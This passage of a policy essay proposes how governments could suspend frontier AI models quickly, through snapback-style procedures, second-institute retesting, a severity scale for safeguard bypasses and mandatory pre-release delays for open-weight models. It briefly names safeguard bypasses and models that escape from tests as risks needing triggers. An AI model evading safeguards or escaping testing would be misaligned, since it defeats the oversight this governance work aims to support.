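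The Iran nuclear deal kept permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to block the return of UN sanctions. A country that believed Iran was breaking the deal could go through a dispute process lasting about 35 days, then notify the Council. Earlier UN sanctions would return 30 days later unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto. Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China rejected the move as invalid.

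An AI agreement could use the same mechanism to cut off chip exports. This might discourage a government from planning a violation, but it would not stop a training run on chips the country already owned. Even if the procedure took only 30 days, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips could finish before it was complete.

Automatic steps are faster because governments decide how to respond before anyone knows whose model will be affected. American stock exchanges similarly halt trading for 15 minutes when a main share index falls by 7%, without first debating whether the fall is justified.

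Suppose an institute reports that a closed model can carry out a forbidden type of cyberattack for ordinary users. Within 24 hours, the developer's home government would have to make the company block that function and stop adding customers. A second institute, from another country, would have 72 hours to repeat the test. If it got the same result, the home government would suspend the model for seven days. The restrictions would end if the second institute could not reproduce the result. Otherwise, they would end after seven days unless the government renewed them and published its reasons.

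This process would take four days, about 6% of a 65-day release interval. Each country would have to give its regulator the necessary powers beforehand. If a government refused to act, other members could immediately suspend chip exports or their own matching obligations. But no procedure could force the United States or China to comply, and threatening to suspend obligations might end the agreement.

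Governments would also need to agree which findings trigger which steps. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a severity scale for ways around a model's safeguards. It would score each bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could use it, and how hard it is to discover. The Fable 5 bypass would score low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same things.

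Such a scale could prevent another suspension based on an unexplained concern. But companies would be helping write the rules for halting their own products, so governments should choose the scores that trigger a response. The scale also doesn't cover undeclared training runs or models that escape from tests, which would need separate triggers.

### Open-weight models leave only the time before release

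Blocking an open-weight model after release mainly affects people who use it through an official service. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, reports that Italy banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's app within 72 hours in early 2025. Anyone could still download the model. Authorities in 13 jurisdictions investigated DeepSeek, but none could recall copies already downloaded.

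CEPS proposes giving legal duties to the platforms that distribute models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face. A platform could remove a dangerous model within hours, which would make it harder for casual users to find. Determined users could still get it from other sites or share it directly. The duties would therefore work best if they required platforms to keep a model offline until testers had finished.

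The EU Code doesn't guarantee that delay. Developers must give the AI Office their safety report by the time they put a model on the market, but can sometimes send the full version up to 15 business days later. Officials could restrict access to a closed model after reading the report, but copies of an open-weight model could be online before they read it.

All four steps of a response therefore have to happen before an open-weight release. The Kimi K3 assessment left British and American officials four days to warn defenders, but only China could have ordered Moonshot to wait. A workable rule would require the developer to wait at least ten days after testers deliver their results before releasing the model, long enough for a second institute to check a serious finding and for the government to decide how to respond.

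This would delay every open-weight release, including harmless ones. Researchers and small companies would get useful models later, while customers of closed models would not face the same wait. The delay is justified for models near the frontier because a mistaken release cannot be undone. It would be much harder to justify for smaller models whose abilities are already widely available.

Suspending a closed model only buys defenders time as well, since open-weight models trail by about four months.

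### False alarms and delay

Acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. Ziosi and colleagues call this problem an "evidence dilemma." A temporary suspension eases the dilemma for closed models, because a government can act on weak evidence and then reverse its decision.

Suppose suspending a model costs its developer and customers $50 million a day, and leaving a dangerous model online would cause $1 billion of damage a day. Suspension is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 5%. If testing reduces that chance to 1%, each further day of suspension costs $50 million to prevent an expected $10 million of damage, and the government should restore access. The figures are invented, but they show why a government needs less evidence to start a suspension than to continue it.

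Shortening mistaken suspensions can matter as much as preventing them. Three developers that each release a flagship every 65 days would together release about 17 a year. If 10% of those releases set off a false alarm, customers would face one or two mistaken suspensions a year. If each lasted 19 days, as the Fable 5 outage did, customers would go without one of the models for about 32 days a year, compared with about seven if each lasted four days.

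A rival government might raise false alarms on purpose to slow a competitor. The second test would make this harder, and a country whose complaints repeatedly failed could be barred for a year from triggering automatic steps. That penalty shouldn't apply to honest mistakes, or testers might not report findings they were unsure of. Governments should also publish how often alarms prove false, because regulators and companies will start to ignore a system that is usually wrong.
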